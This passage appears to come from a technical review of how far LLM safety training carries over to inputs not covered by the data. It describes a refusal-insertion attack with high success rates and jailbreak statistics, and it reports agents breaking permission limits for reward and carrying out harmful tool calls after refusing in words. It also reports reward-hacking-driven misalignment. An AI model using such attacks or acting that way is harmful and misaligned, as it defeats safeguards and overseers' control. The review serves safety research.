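Applying this view consistently led the researchers to a new attack. They inserted a short harmful passage at a random point inside a refusal and let the model continue. The attack worked more than 75 per cent of the time on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9b-it. Training models to recover from harmful openings helped less against these insertions than against prefilling. The set of possible partial responses is as open-ended as the set of prompts, and training on one kind of partial response doesn't guarantee safety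 on the others.

### Responses missing from preference pairs

DPO has a further gap because it learns only from the two responses in each pair. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) points out that DPO's loss has no explicit gradient signal to raise the probability of a good response that appears in no pair. The loss also leaves out any bad response that appears in no pair.

Suppose a model can respond to a harmful prompt in three ways, and the dataset has one pair, in which the refusal is preferred to harmful answer 1:

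| Response | Before training | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Harmful answer 1 | 0.80 | 0.009 | 0.0001 |
| Harmful answer 2 (in no pair) | 0.10 | 0.091 | 0.9899 |

The DPO loss depends on the ratio between the probabilities of the refusal and harmful answer 1. That ratio is 100 to 1 in both outcomes, so their losses are equal, even though in outcome B the model almost always gives the other harmful answer and is less likely to refuse than it was before training. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that both responses in a pair can lose probability while their ratio moves in the preferred direction. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) shows that a model can minimize the loss while putting nearly all its probability on responses outside the training set, which are often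 gibberish.

These results show what the loss permits, but not what usually happens. In a network with shared weights, lowering the probability of one harmful answer will often lower the probability of similar ones. RLHF also offers some protection, because a model drifting towards a different harmful answer would start to sample it, and the reward model could then give it a low score.

Xiang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Steering Optimization*, argue that training a model against a response achieves little if the model would hardly ever have produced it. They trained a generator to write rejected responses that the model might plausibly give. Llama 3's win rate on a general chat test was 35.0 per cent with this method, compared with 29.5 per cent with a similar one, but they didn't test safety. If the same holds for harmful answers, training against crude, unlikely ones would do little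 to prevent the more fluent ones the model would write itself.

Sometimes both responses to a harmful prompt are unsafe. Plain DPO then raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other, and if the labels record helpfulness, the preferred response may be the more useful of two dangerous answers. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, drop such pairs, reasoning that an ideally safe model gives both responses almost no probability, so the model has nothing useful to learn from their order. This avoids rewarding harm, but it removes any prompt that has only such pairs from the alignment dataset.

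### When every sample earns the same reward

Reinforcement learning can score any response the model writes, but it learns from differences between the scores. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove that the expected gradient for a prompt x obeys

‖∇V(x)‖ ≤ 6Lκ s^(2/3),

where V(x) is the expected reward, s is the standard deviation of the reward over the model's responses, L is the response length, and κ limits how fast the scores change with the weights. A small spread in rewards therefore means a weak gradient, even when every reward is low.

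A prompt that the model almost always answers harmfully is therefore the hardest to correct. Suppose it refuses with probability 0.001 and only refusals earn a reward of 1. The derivative of the expected reward with respect to the logit of refusing is 0.001 × 0.999, or about 0.001. Supervised fine-tuning on a written refusal gives a derivative of 0.999 for the same logit, about a thousand times as large.

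Razin and colleagues ran their experiments on general text-generation tasks with small models. Three of seven datasets contained many inputs whose rewards were low and hardly varied, and reinforcement learning did little for those inputs. A short round of supervised fine-tuning beforehand helped. On some datasets, fine-tuning on 1 per cent of the inputs was enough for reinforcement learning to reach 96 per cent of the reward it achieved after fine-tuning on all of them.

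*ExTra* (2026) proves that in group-based methods like the one used for Olmo 3, when all the responses in a group get the same reward, the only remaining signal comes from the KL regulariser, if there is one. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this as a benefit, because training automatically concentrates on prompts that the model gets right only some of the time. This is convenient in mathematics, where a model can return to the hardest problems later, but in safety training the prompts that drop out include those on which the model is most reliably harmful.

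Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, calculate how often a group contains both safe and unsafe responses. If each of G samples is safe with probability p, the chance is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

If the model gives a safe response with probability p, the chance that a group of eight samples contains at least one is 57 per cent when p is 0.1, 8 per cent when p is 0.01, and below 1 per cent when p is 0.001. The method strongly reinforces a single safe response among eight, because it divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, but the model has to produce that response first. In the reported training runs on harmful prompts, about half of the groups of eight were entirely unsafe.

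Developers sometimes add a bonus for varied responses to encourage exploration. Chen and colleagues show that when all the responses within reach are unsafe, this bonus just spreads probability more evenly among them. If two harmful answers have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the bonus is as strong as the KL penalty, the optimal probabilities are about 0.67 and 0.33. In their experiments, responses to difficult prompts became more varied but stayed mostly unsafe.

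Their remedy includes supervised training on a safe reference answer for each harmful prompt, which provides a gradient even when every sample fails. The full method reduced Qwen3-4B's rate of harmful responses on one benchmark from 38.2 to 3.2 per cent, while ordinary group-based training reduced it to 32.6 per cent. The method also changes the rewards, the choice of samples and the KL term, so the improvement can't be attributed to the reference answers alone.

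The signal also disappears when every sampled response earns full reward. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) describes early runs on harmful prompts alone in which the reward quickly levelled off and the model's responses became much shorter. Many harmless responses earn full reward, so a model can give a brief refusal and stop reasoning about the request. Once every sample in a group is such a refusal, the model learns nothing more from that prompt, even if it would still give a harmful answer to the same request after a few prefilled tokens.

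## Does regularisation pull uncovered inputs back to the pretrained model?

Lian and colleagues also claim that the regulariser keeps pulling the model towards its pretrained behaviour on uncovered inputs. This could be true even though the safety gradient doesn't vanish for particular inputs, because a regulariser might undo what safety training changed. They justify the claim in one step of their proof by describing both the KL divergence and the squared change in the weights as "defined globally", but this is true only of the squared change in the weights.

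Developers have four main ways of keeping a model close to an earlier one. In this table, θ₀ stands for the pretrained weights, and β, λ and κ set the strength of each method:

| Method | Addition to the loss | Inputs it acts on directly |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty in RLHF | β E[KL(π ‖ π₀)] | Training prompts |
| Reference model in DPO | None (π₀ is inside the safety term) | Training pairs |
| Weight penalty | (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² | All, through the weights |
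| Mixing in pretraining text | −κ E[log π(text)] | The pretraining text in the mix |

### The KL penalty and DPO's reference model

Lian and colleagues' own formula for RLHF averages the KL divergence over the same prompts as the reward. An uncovered prompt has zero weight in both averages, so if leaving it out removes the safety term, it also removes the KL term. In a lookup table, where each prompt has its own entry, training would leave the uncovered prompt's entry as it was in the pretrained model, so there would be no change to pull back.

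When prompts share weights, both terms affect uncovered inputs through those weights. Suppose again that the harmful prompts a and b have an overlap of 0.6 and only a is in the training data. The model starts by refusing each with probability 0.1, and refusing a earns a reward of 1. The best logit at a is the starting logit plus 1/β, and the logit at b rises by 0.6/β. With β at 0.2, the model refuses a with probability 0.94 and b with probability 0.69. With β at 0.5, the probabilities are 0.45 and 0.27.

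The stronger penalty keeps b closer to its pretrained behaviour, but only by limiting how much training changes a. The reward and the penalty both affect b in proportion to the overlap, so in this model there is no region where the penalty has an effect and the reward does not.

In a real dataset with many prompts, the balance between the penalty and the safety term can differ between inputs. The gradient for a dangerous request written as a coding exercise may overlap more with the gradients for ordinary coding prompts, where the penalty keeps the model close to its reference, than with those for the harmful prompts used to train refusal. The penalty could then outweigh the safety term. This version of Lian and colleagues' claim is plausible, but it depends on gradient overlaps, not on which inputs the data leaves out.

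Even on covered prompts, a KL penalty is a loose constraint. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) points out that a small KL divergence permits a huge relative change in the probability of a rare response. If the divergence is ε and the trained model gives a response with probability π, that response can be roughly exp(ε/π) times as likely as under the reference model. For a divergence of 0.1 and a probability of 1 per cent, that is about 22,000 times.

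DPO's constraint is looser still. Song and colleagues prove that RLHF can control the KL divergence because it samples from the current model, whereas DPO uses only the responses in its pairs and can end up infinitely far from the reference. That requires a response to which the reference gives zero probability. Real language models give every response some probability, so the practical danger is a very large divergence. Song and colleagues' coverage conditions apply only to prompts with probability above zero, so they don't constrain either method on uncovered prompts.

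### Weight penalties and pretraining text

A weight penalty comes closest to what Lian and colleagues describe. Its gradient, λ(θ − θ₀), contains no average over prompts, and moving the weights all the way back to their pretrained values, θ₀, would restore pretrained behaviour on every input. The pull is zero at the start of training, when the weights equal θ₀, and grows in proportion to their distance from θ₀.

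Suppose developers fine-tune the two-prompt model on refusals of a, with λ = 0.1. The penalty balances the safety gradient when the logit at a has risen by about 3.0. The model then refuses a with probability 0.70 and b with 0.41. Without the penalty, both probabilities would keep rising. The penalty therefore weakens refusal at both prompts, not just at b, which the data does not cover.

The penalty can change behaviour on b but not on a in a different case, where an earlier stage of training taught the model to refuse b through a weight that has no effect on a. In later training on a alone, the safety gradient for that weight is zero, so the penalty gradually returns it to its pretrained value. The model then starts complying with b again while still refusing a. This pull towards pretrained behaviour requires a penalty centred on the pretrained weights. The weight decay in standard optimisers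 instead pulls weights towards zero, which has the same effect only when developers freeze the original weights and train a small set of added ones.

*Beyond Reasoning Gains* (2025) describes how OpenAI mixed pretraining text into InstructGPT's training to limit the loss of general abilities. Training on this text also rewards the model for predicting the unsafe passages in it, so it favours pretrained behaviour on some uncovered inputs. The effect should be strongest on requests that look like ordinary documents. Lian and colleagues report that DeepSeek R1 treated harmful requests as academic exercises when they came without the usual chat formatting, but this doesn't show that pretraining text in the later training was the cause.

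A pretrained model already predicts pretraining text well, so adding a loss term on that text mostly resists change, much as a weight penalty does. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still uses InstructGPT as its example of this approach, and notes that the approach needs extra computation and careful tuning of the mixture. Several recent methods mix in instructions and answers instead of raw pretraining text, so the added term favours different behaviour.

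Without any regulariser, as in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, behaviour on uncovered inputs depends only on the starting weights and on transfer.

### A penalty that protects safe behaviour

The same pull can make a model safer if the reference model is safe. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on bad advice or insecure code, with and without a KL penalty towards the original model. They computed the penalty only on the training data, then asked general questions unrelated to it. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers:

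| Training data | General questions, no penalty → penalty | Questions like the training data, no penalty → penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | 19.8 → 1.6 | 51.7 → 35.8 |
| Legal | 25.3 → 2.2 | 22.7 → 8.7 |
| Security | 26.3 → 2.0 | 16.8 → 6.6 |
| Code | 4.0 → 0.4 | 51.6 → 25.7 |

The KL penalty was computed only on training data, but it reduced misalignment on the general questions by more than 90 per cent. Such a penalty can therefore preserve behaviour on inputs very different from the training data. The reduction was larger on general questions than on questions like the training data. If safety training works the same way, a penalty towards an unsafe reference model would weaken refusals more on unfamiliar requests than on familiar ones.

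That pattern can arise without the penalty acting directly on uncovered inputs. In the two-prompt model, raising β from 0.2 to 0.5 cut the probability of refusal by 52 per cent at a and 61 per cent at b, although the penalty acted only at a. The percentages in Kaczér and colleagues' experiment also come from single runs and depend on a cut-off score for misalignment.

Their other results show that the choice of regulariser matters. A penalty on changes in the model's activations, also computed on the training data, had almost no effect, and the medical model still gave misaligned answers to 20.2 per cent of general questions. The KL penalty worked but could block legitimate learning. On three sets of algebra problems with the meanings of the operators swapped, models trained with it scored 0 or 1 per cent, compared with 30 to 38 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. It did not harm performance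 on questions in Faroese, where the score rose from 41.6 to 44.6 per cent.

Kaczér and colleagues preferred to mix in a small amount of ordinary instruction data. They chose examples that the aligned model predicted much better than deliberately misaligned models did, and removed refusals because these made answers less coherent. Adding 5 per cent of such data reduced general misalignment by 94 per cent on average, and the models still learned the narrow task. The examples came from general conversation, so this method covers more kinds of input than a penalty applied only to the narrow data.

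A penalty may protect a model only while it is applied. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, a KL penalty confined a model's misalignment to one field, but the model became broadly misaligned when training continued without the penalty. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that differences in response length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to erase misalignment almost at once, so such changes may not reverse as easily as they appear to.

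### Changing the reference for harmful prompts

If the reference model complies with a harmful prompt nine times in ten, a KL penalty favours a model that does the same. *RL's Razor* (2025) recommends that later training explicitly minimise KL divergence from the base model, to avoid forgetting. This makes sense for preserving useful abilities, but it would also preserve harmful tendencies in the base model.

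Su and colleagues proposed in 2024 to change what the reference model sees. For a harmful prompt x, they add an instruction to follow community guidelines and ethical standards, which gives a safer prompt xₛ. The reference model answers xₛ, while the model in training still answers x:

L(θ) = −E[r(x, y)] + β E[KL(π(· | x) ‖ π₀(· | xₛ))]

Harmless prompts are left unchanged. Suppose the reference model refuses x with probability 0.1 and xₛ with probability 0.5, and the reward for refusing adds 2 to the log-odds. The best model then refuses x with probability 0.45 under the ordinary penalty and 0.88 under the modified one. The improvement comes from safe behaviour that the reference model already shows when given the extra instruction.

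Su and colleagues tested the DPO version of this change with direct requests and ten kinds of jailbreak. Compared with ordinary DPO, it lowered the average attack success rate from 42.0 to 37.0 per cent on HarmBench and from 28.4 to 20.9 per cent on 100 prompts from AdvBench. The modified version scored slightly lower on a general chat test, 6.6 instead of 6.8. The training data presumably did not cover many of the jailbreaks, so the change probably helped beyond the training prompts, but more than a third of the HarmBench attacks still worked. Adding the instruction to harmless prompts as well made the model less safe than adding it only to harmful ones.

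*KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) analyses training with several reference models at once, so a developer could include a safer one. The paper's guarantee for the DPO version with the usual KL penalty still depends on how well the data covers possible responses.

### Matching a safe model and projecting gradients

Companies that let customers fine-tune a model face the problem of keeping its existing refusals. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, add a loss on a small set of alignment prompts:

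L_safe(θ) = E[KL(π_safe(· | x) ‖ π(· | x))]

Here π_safe is the frozen, safety-trained original model. The loss compares the two models' probabilities for every possible token, so it contains more information than a single written refusal.

Their method also changes the gradient of the customer's task, g_user, when it conflicts with g_safe, the gradient of this loss. If the dot product of the two is negative, the training step replaces g_user with

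g_user − [(g_user · g_safe) / ‖g_safe‖²] g_safe.

To first order, the projection removes the part of the update that would increase the safety loss. Since fine-tuning starts from the safe model, L_safe and its gradient are zero at first, so the projection can have an effect only after the customer's data has moved the model.

Yi and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B on 1,000 customer examples and used 100 alignment examples to protect its refusals. When a quarter of the customer data was harmful, the model gave unsafe responses to 53.8 per cent of harmful test prompts after ordinary fine-tuning, 37.5 per cent after fine-tuning with safety examples mixed in, and 4.2 per cent with their full method. Accuracy on the customer's task hardly changed. The test prompts and the alignment examples both came from versions of BeaverTails, so the test shows good protection on new prompts of a familiar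 kind but doesn't cover unfamiliar formats or languages.

Sun and colleagues use a projection for the opposite purpose, to stop safety training from damaging general abilities. They compute gradients on small datasets for abilities such as reasoning, coding and truthfulness, and remove the components of the safety gradient g that lie in the space those gradients span:

g̃ = g − U(Uᵀg),

where the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors spanning that space. A small step along g̃ leaves the loss on those datasets unchanged to first order. With supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO, this raised the average gain across safety and general tests from 34.0 to 42.7 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and from 19.7 to 33.0 per cent for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. These averages combine very different tests, so they don't show how well refusals carried over to uncovered requests.

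The projection that protects general abilities can also make refusals spread less to some uncovered requests and more to others. Suppose the training step towards refusal is (0.6, 0.8) and the direction for coding ability is (1, 0). The projection removes the part of the step along the coding direction, which leaves (0, 0.8). For a dangerous request in the form of a coding task, let (0.8, 0.6) be the direction that increases refusal. Its dot product with the step falls from 0.96 to 0.48, so the projection halves the transfer. For another request, whose direction is (−0.6, 0.8), the dot product rises from 0.28 to 0.64.

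### Losses on prompts without labelled answers

A KL penalty needs no labelled answers, so developers could apply it to far more prompts than the safety data contains. Song and colleagues' hybrid method, HyPO, trains on fixed preference pairs and applies a separate KL term to unlabelled responses from the current model. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) gives this KL term its own prompt distribution. A broad distribution would protect safe behaviour on inputs that the preference pairs leave out if the reference model is safe, but would create the pull that Lian and colleagues describe if it is unsafe. Song and colleagues found that HyPO outperformed DPO on summarisation and general chat, but those results don't settle whether it helps with safety.

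Consistency training takes its targets from the model's own behaviour on an easier version of the same prompt. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) has the model answer a plain prompt, then wraps that prompt in a jailbreak or text that invites flattery and trains the model to give its original answer. This makes the wrapped prompt a covered input without anyone writing a refusal. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) extends the tests to responses that begin with prefilled text.

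Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, provide a clear test on uncovered inputs. Two copies of a model receive the same harmful request in, say, Bengali. The frozen "teacher" copy also receives an English translation and an instruction to reason in English before answering in Bengali. The "student" copy sees only the Bengali. At each token of a response, the loss measures

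KL(π_student(· | request) ‖ π_teacher(· | request, English version, instruction)),

where both copies also read the response so far. The method gives extra weight to tokens where the teacher is confident and the student disagrees. It needs translated requests but no written answers.

Training used requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, and the tests added six other languages. On the MultiJail collection, the best version reduced Llama-3-8B-Instruct's failure rate from 69.5 to 4.1 per cent in Swahili and from 39.4 to 5.1 per cent in Javanese. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning reduced the Swahili rate only to 50.8 per cent. The new method also kept the model's score on a multilingual knowledge test at 48.2 per cent, while supervised fine-tuning reduced it to 17.7 per cent. These results show that training with a loss that uses no labelled answers can make a model safer in languages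 absent from the training data.

Qwen3-8B had a much higher failure rate in Swahili, at 63.8 per cent after training, but most of those failures were invalid answers. Only 6.7 per cent of all responses were unsafe. The model could reason safely in English but struggled to write in Swahili.

Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a model that is already safe in a language it knows well. *MPO* (2025) found a similar limit with another multilingual method. That method uses the difference in reward between safe and unsafe responses in a model's strongest language as a target for other languages. Safety barely improved when the target came from Arabic, Bengali or Swahili instead.

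The quality of the reference also matters during training. Training with a frozen teacher, as in Qin and colleagues' main experiments, lowered Qwen3-8B's average failure rate on MultiJail from 21.7 to 10.0 per cent. When they instead moved the teacher 5 per cent of the way towards the student at each update, training raised the failure rate to 35.5 per cent. They attribute this to the updates damaging the teacher's safeguards, so that the student learned to match a less safe model.

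## How far safety training transfers in experiments

The competing views predict different results when researchers test a model on uncovered inputs before and after safety training. If the model keeps its earlier behaviour on these inputs, the two scores should match. If the training carries over through shared weights, the scores should differ, especially on inputs that the model processes much like the training data. If the data leaves behaviour undetermined, the scores could rise or fall, and the change could differ between models trained on the same data. If the problem is that the data lacks certain kinds of response, the model should be less safe when it has to produce something that the training responses never contained, such as a software command.

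In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct gave no harmful answers to 200 requests in English, but it complied with 13.7 per cent of the translated versions. A test run only after training, like this one, can't show whether safety training had any effect in other languages. When researchers do have an earlier version to compare, it is usually a model that its developer had already trained for safety, on data that may be unpublished, so most of these experiments measure what further safety training adds.

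### Wording and permission scope

Safety training should transfer most easily to rules that differ only slightly from those in training. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, trained Qwen3.5-4B as an agent that acts by calling software tools. In one kind of task, the agent completes computing jobs using an outside service and is permitted to send it only a limited number of requests. The software doesn't enforce the limit, so an agent that ignores it gets more work done and earns a higher reward.

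Safety training used the reward

R_task − λI,

where I is 1 if the agent broke a rule at any point and 0 otherwise, and λ was 1. Suppose the best run within the rules earns 0.7 and the best run that breaks them earns 0.9. Without the penalty, breaking the rules pays better by 0.2. With it, the second run earns −0.1. Any λ above 0.2 would make obedience the better strategy, at least for an agent that finds the best run of each kind.

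Shen compared the starting model with one trained on task reward alone and one trained with the penalty. The tests included 24 new tasks with different allowances and two wordings of the rule. Across 288 attempts with limited permission, the starting model committed 10 "profitable" violations, meaning ones that earned more than any run within the rules could. The model trained on task reward alone committed 135, and the model trained with the penalty committed one. So the safety training carried over to new wordings, although the starting model's rate was already low.

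A harder test changed the scope of the permission. In training, the limit applied to the total number of requests. In the new tasks, each account had its own limit, and the agent was not allowed to use one account's spare allowance for another. Profitable violations fell from 15 of 96 attempts before training to 3 afterwards. When the permission was wider, the safety-trained model did more useful work than the starting model, so the drop was not merely a result of the model acting less.

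Other tests moved further from the training tasks. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the agent broke any rule, whether or not it profited:

| Test | Starting model | Task reward only | With safety penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks with a limit on total requests | 27 | 75 | 8 |
| Separate limit for each account | 34 | 81 | 16 |
| Rules about evidence that change during the task | 33 | 47 | 11 |
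| Changing rules about both evidence and permission | 58 | 55 | 44 |
| Allocating resources, after training only on software repair | 63 | 74 | 63 |

The benefit is large in the first three rows, smaller in the fourth and absent in the last. For the last experiment, Shen mainly compares the two trained models, with profitable violations falling from 45 per cent in one to 27 per cent in the other. But the starting model's rate was 32 per cent, so most of that difference arose because training on task reward had raised the rate. Compared with the starting model, there were three fewer violations in 62 attempts.

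Overlap between tasks could explain this pattern, unlike a sharp boundary at the edge of the training data. The last row is close to what Lian and colleagues would expect. But every test included the applicable rules in its instructions, so the results measure how reliably a model obeys a rule it has just read, not whether it would recognise a danger that nobody had mentioned.

### Languages

*How I Aligned Your Model* provides the broadest comparison across languages. Its training prompts came from 2,000 harmful English prompts, which the researchers turned into templates, translated and filled with new details in 44 languages. They trained three instruction-tuned models on refusals and harmless answers, then on preference pairs. The test used requests from a different source in 43 of the training languages (all except English) and 16 others. The table shows the percentage of translated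 harmful requests that each model answered unsafely:

| Model | Trained languages, before → after | Other languages, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.2 → 1.1 | 11.0 → 2.3 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 24.3 → 2.8 | 15.1 → 3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 → 2.0 | 16.0 → 2.1 |

Unsafe answers fell by 87 to 89 per cent in the trained languages and by 78 to 87 per cent in the 16 languages that had no prompts in the extra safety loss. This is strong evidence against the claim that models keep their earlier behaviour on inputs the training data does not cover.

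A model could produce such figures by refusing everything, so the researchers also tested harmless requests built from the same templates. Across the non-English languages, the average refusal rate on these requests fell from 10.3 to 6.3 per cent for Apertus and rose only from 4.5 to 5.3 per cent for Llama. Those two models had become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Olmo's rate rose from 2.7 to 19.8 per cent, so some of its apparent gain in safety came from a general tendency to refuse.

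Some individual results were also weaker than the averages suggest. In Zulu, which was not in the safety training data, Apertus's rate of unsafe answers fell only from 12.4 to 9.7 per cent, while Llama's fell from 26.9 to 6.4. In Hausa, which was also absent, Apertus's rate fell from 11.1 to 6.9 per cent. Olmo's rate rose from 5.8 to 23.1 per cent in Amharic, even though the data included that language. The presence of a language in the data therefore did not reliably predict the result.

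Similarity between languages explains part of the variation. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) found that safety transferred better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech, and that training in English alone did not ensure safety in other languages, even for the same categories of harm. But in *How I Aligned Your Model*, Apertus's rates fell from 13.7 to 1.7 per cent in Basque and from 13.7 to 1.3 per cent in Georgian, though neither language has a close relative among the 44 training languages. Safety in Zulu improved much less, even though the training data included Swahili, a related language. Transfer probably also depends on how proficient the model already is in the language.

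Research on models' internal activity also suggests that the connection between languages varies in strength. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that prompts in languages with little training text were only weakly connected to the patterns of activity that models use for safety in English. That evidence is correlational. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) instead trained the pathways inside a model that several languages share for safety. When the researchers left a language such as Bengali, Korean or Hungarian out of this training, the safe behaviour still carried over to it. Both results can hold, because a connection can be weak at first and grow stronger with training.

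Poor comprehension makes these measurements harder to interpret. A model that can't write usable Swahili will give few harmful answers in Swahili, so it may look safe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), 87 per cent of Qwen3-8B's Swahili responses were invalid before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on other languages lowered that rate by about 10 per cent, and unsafe answers rose correspondingly. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, however, successful jailbreaks in Swahili and Javanese fell by about 3 per cent. Olmo's result in Amharic may have a similar cause to Qwen3-8B's, because a model that learns to write coherent answers in a language also becomes able to write harmful ones.

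All these comparisons start from instruction-tuned models. *How I Aligned Your Model* also trained models that had only been pretrained, using its safety data and matching harmless answers but no general instructions. On PolyTox, a multilingual test of toxic output where lower scores are safer, Llama-3.1-8B went from 48.2 to 2.0 and Olmo-3-7B from 45.9 to 1.5. These models had clearly not kept their pretrained behaviour, but the training also taught them to respond as an assistant instead of continuing a text, and that change alone could have removed much of the toxic output.

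### Kinds of harm

A request in a familiar language and format can still involve an unfamiliar danger. Safety data for models that read images mostly covers requests with an openly harmful purpose or a visibly unsafe scene. *OOD-MMSafe* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contains 455 innocent-sounding questions, each paired with an image that makes the obvious answer dangerous. One such pair would be a question about keeping a room warm and a photograph of a charcoal grill indoors. A model fails if its answer gives no sign that it detected the hazard.

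Wen and colleagues trained models with direct preference optimisation on two public safety datasets, BeaverTails-V and SPA-VL. They also used SIUO, an existing test of questions and images that are harmless separately but risky together:

| Model and training data | Hidden hazards missed (%), before → after | Safe answers on SIUO (%), before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, BeaverTails-V | 82.6 → 70.5 | 34.3 → 58.4 |
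| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, SPA-VL | 82.6 → 84.4 | 34.3 → 36.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, BeaverTails-V | 67.5 → 78.7 | 68.9 → 56.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, SPA-VL | 67.5 → 69.0 | 68.9 → 45.5 |

On both tests, training on BeaverTails-V improved the results of Qwen2.5-VL but worsened those of Qwen3-VL, which had performed better before the training. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older and weaker model, training on the same dataset reduced missed hazards by 14.1 percentage points. The reduction was 38.9 points when Wen and colleagues rewrote the questions to make the harmful purpose explicit, which is the kind of harm the training covered.

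Wen and colleagues call this pattern a "preference ceiling". They argue that Qwen3-VL's own reasoning had become better than the preferred responses in the data, so training it to imitate those responses held it back. Two findings support this. Punctuation made up 56.1 per cent of the tokens whose probabilities changed most, which suggests the model was mainly learning a style. And when the researchers put a safety policy in the prompt instead of training the model, it missed only 16.7 per cent of hazards. It could already recognise most of them but usually didn't without a reminder.

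The difference may not be due to strength, because the two Qwen models also differ in design and earlier training. Wen and colleagues chose test questions that leading models had failed, so the overall failure rates are unrepresentative, but this selection doesn't explain why training raised one of them by 11 points. That rise is hard to reconcile with the view that training leaves a model's behaviour on uncovered inputs unchanged. It is consistent with a negative overlap between gradients, or with a dataset that doesn't specify how the model should handle unmentioned hazards. Wen and colleagues reduced Qwen3-VL's rate of missed hazards to 5.7 per cent with a new training method. The training set included 1,583 examples produced by the same process as the test, so the improvement mostly shows the value of covering this kind of harm.

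### From chat to tool calls

An agent that refuses a request in words may still carry it out with a tool. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, observed this in all six models they tested, and 219 such cases remained even when the system's instructions stressed safety. In *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), which used 2,304 prompts, models with tools carried out up to 66 per cent of the requests they had refused in chat. Cartagena and Teixeira's results show that refusals in chat are a poor guide to an agent's safety. They also conclude that text safety "does not transfer" to tool calls, but they can't show that nothing transferred without scores from before the refusal training.

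In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) fine-tuned seven open models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers. The data contained no tools or tool calls. They then gave the models a tool for fetching web pages and 296 new harmful requests, each with a link to a relevant page. They also asked the models to summarise the same pages, to check that the models could still use the tool normally.

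In three models, the refusal training clearly changed the tool calls. The share of harmful requests for which the model fetched the page fell by 61.5 percentage points for Mistral-Nemo-12B, 54.8 for Hermes-3 and 19.6 for Llama-3.1-8B. All three still fetched the page for at least 94.9 per cent of the summaries. The results for the other four models are inconclusive. Llama-3.2-3B made fewer harmful calls but also fetched the page for only 80.7 per cent of the summaries. Qwen2.5-7B produced repeated tool-call tokens, and Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B stopped using the tool even for summaries. Nawal and colleagues ran one training recipe once on each model, so they describe the results as a pilot.

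Training on text alone can therefore change tool calls, contrary to the strict version of the coverage argument, but it left many harmful calls in place. Before the extra training, 33.6 per cent of the calls that the seven models made for harmful requests came with a written refusal in the same turn.

In some models, written refusals and refusals to call a tool share a mechanism, but it accounts for only part of the problem. Nawal and colleagues found a direction in each model's activations that separates written refusals from compliance, and added it at the point where the model decides whether to call the tool. Compared with adding a random direction, this reduced harmful calls by 71.4 points in Mistral-Nemo, 33.3 in Hermes-3 and 5.8 in Llama-3.1-8B. The effects of refusal training follow the same order, as expected if the training worked partly through this direction, but three models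 are too few to establish this. In Qwen2.5-7B, the same intervention increased harmful calls by 11.9 points. *Behavior Beyond Text* found that the internal signal for refusal was weaker during tool use in four of five models, but restoring it corrected only a minority of unsafe calls in four of the five.

Counting tool calls alone can mislead about a model's safety, because fetching a page is not itself harmful and a model that doesn't fetch it may still answer the request from memory. Mistral-7B originally gave harmful responses to 67.2 per cent of harmful requests, although it used the tool for only 7.8 per cent of them, the lowest rate of the seven models.

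Commercial models show a similar contrast. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 fetched the page for 21 to 44 per cent of the harmful requests and 93 to 99 per cent of the harmless requests for summaries. The developers may have trained these models to refuse harmful tool calls directly, so the results do not establish that refusals learned in chat carry over to tools.

A 2025 study by Anthropic, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, points to weaker transfer. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues trained a model with reinforcement learning in programming environments where it could cheat, and the model became misaligned more broadly. Safety training on ordinary chat prompts then made it behave well in tests that resembled chat, but much of the misalignment persisted in agentic tasks. The coverage argument predicts this result, because the safety training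 covered chat but not agentic tasks.

### New tasks for the same agent

An agent can also fail to stay safe when its tools remain the same and only its task changes. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* studies this first in a control problem, where a system's state x changes according to

x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + Dw_t,

where u is the controller's action and w is a disturbance. The task is a matrix Q that sets the cost of each deviation from the target state, and a fixed matrix R sets the cost of acting. For every Q there is a best controller K(Q), which turns the current state into an action. K_unsafe is the best choice for random disturbances with an average of zero, and K_safe is the best choice for the worst disturbances that the system might face.

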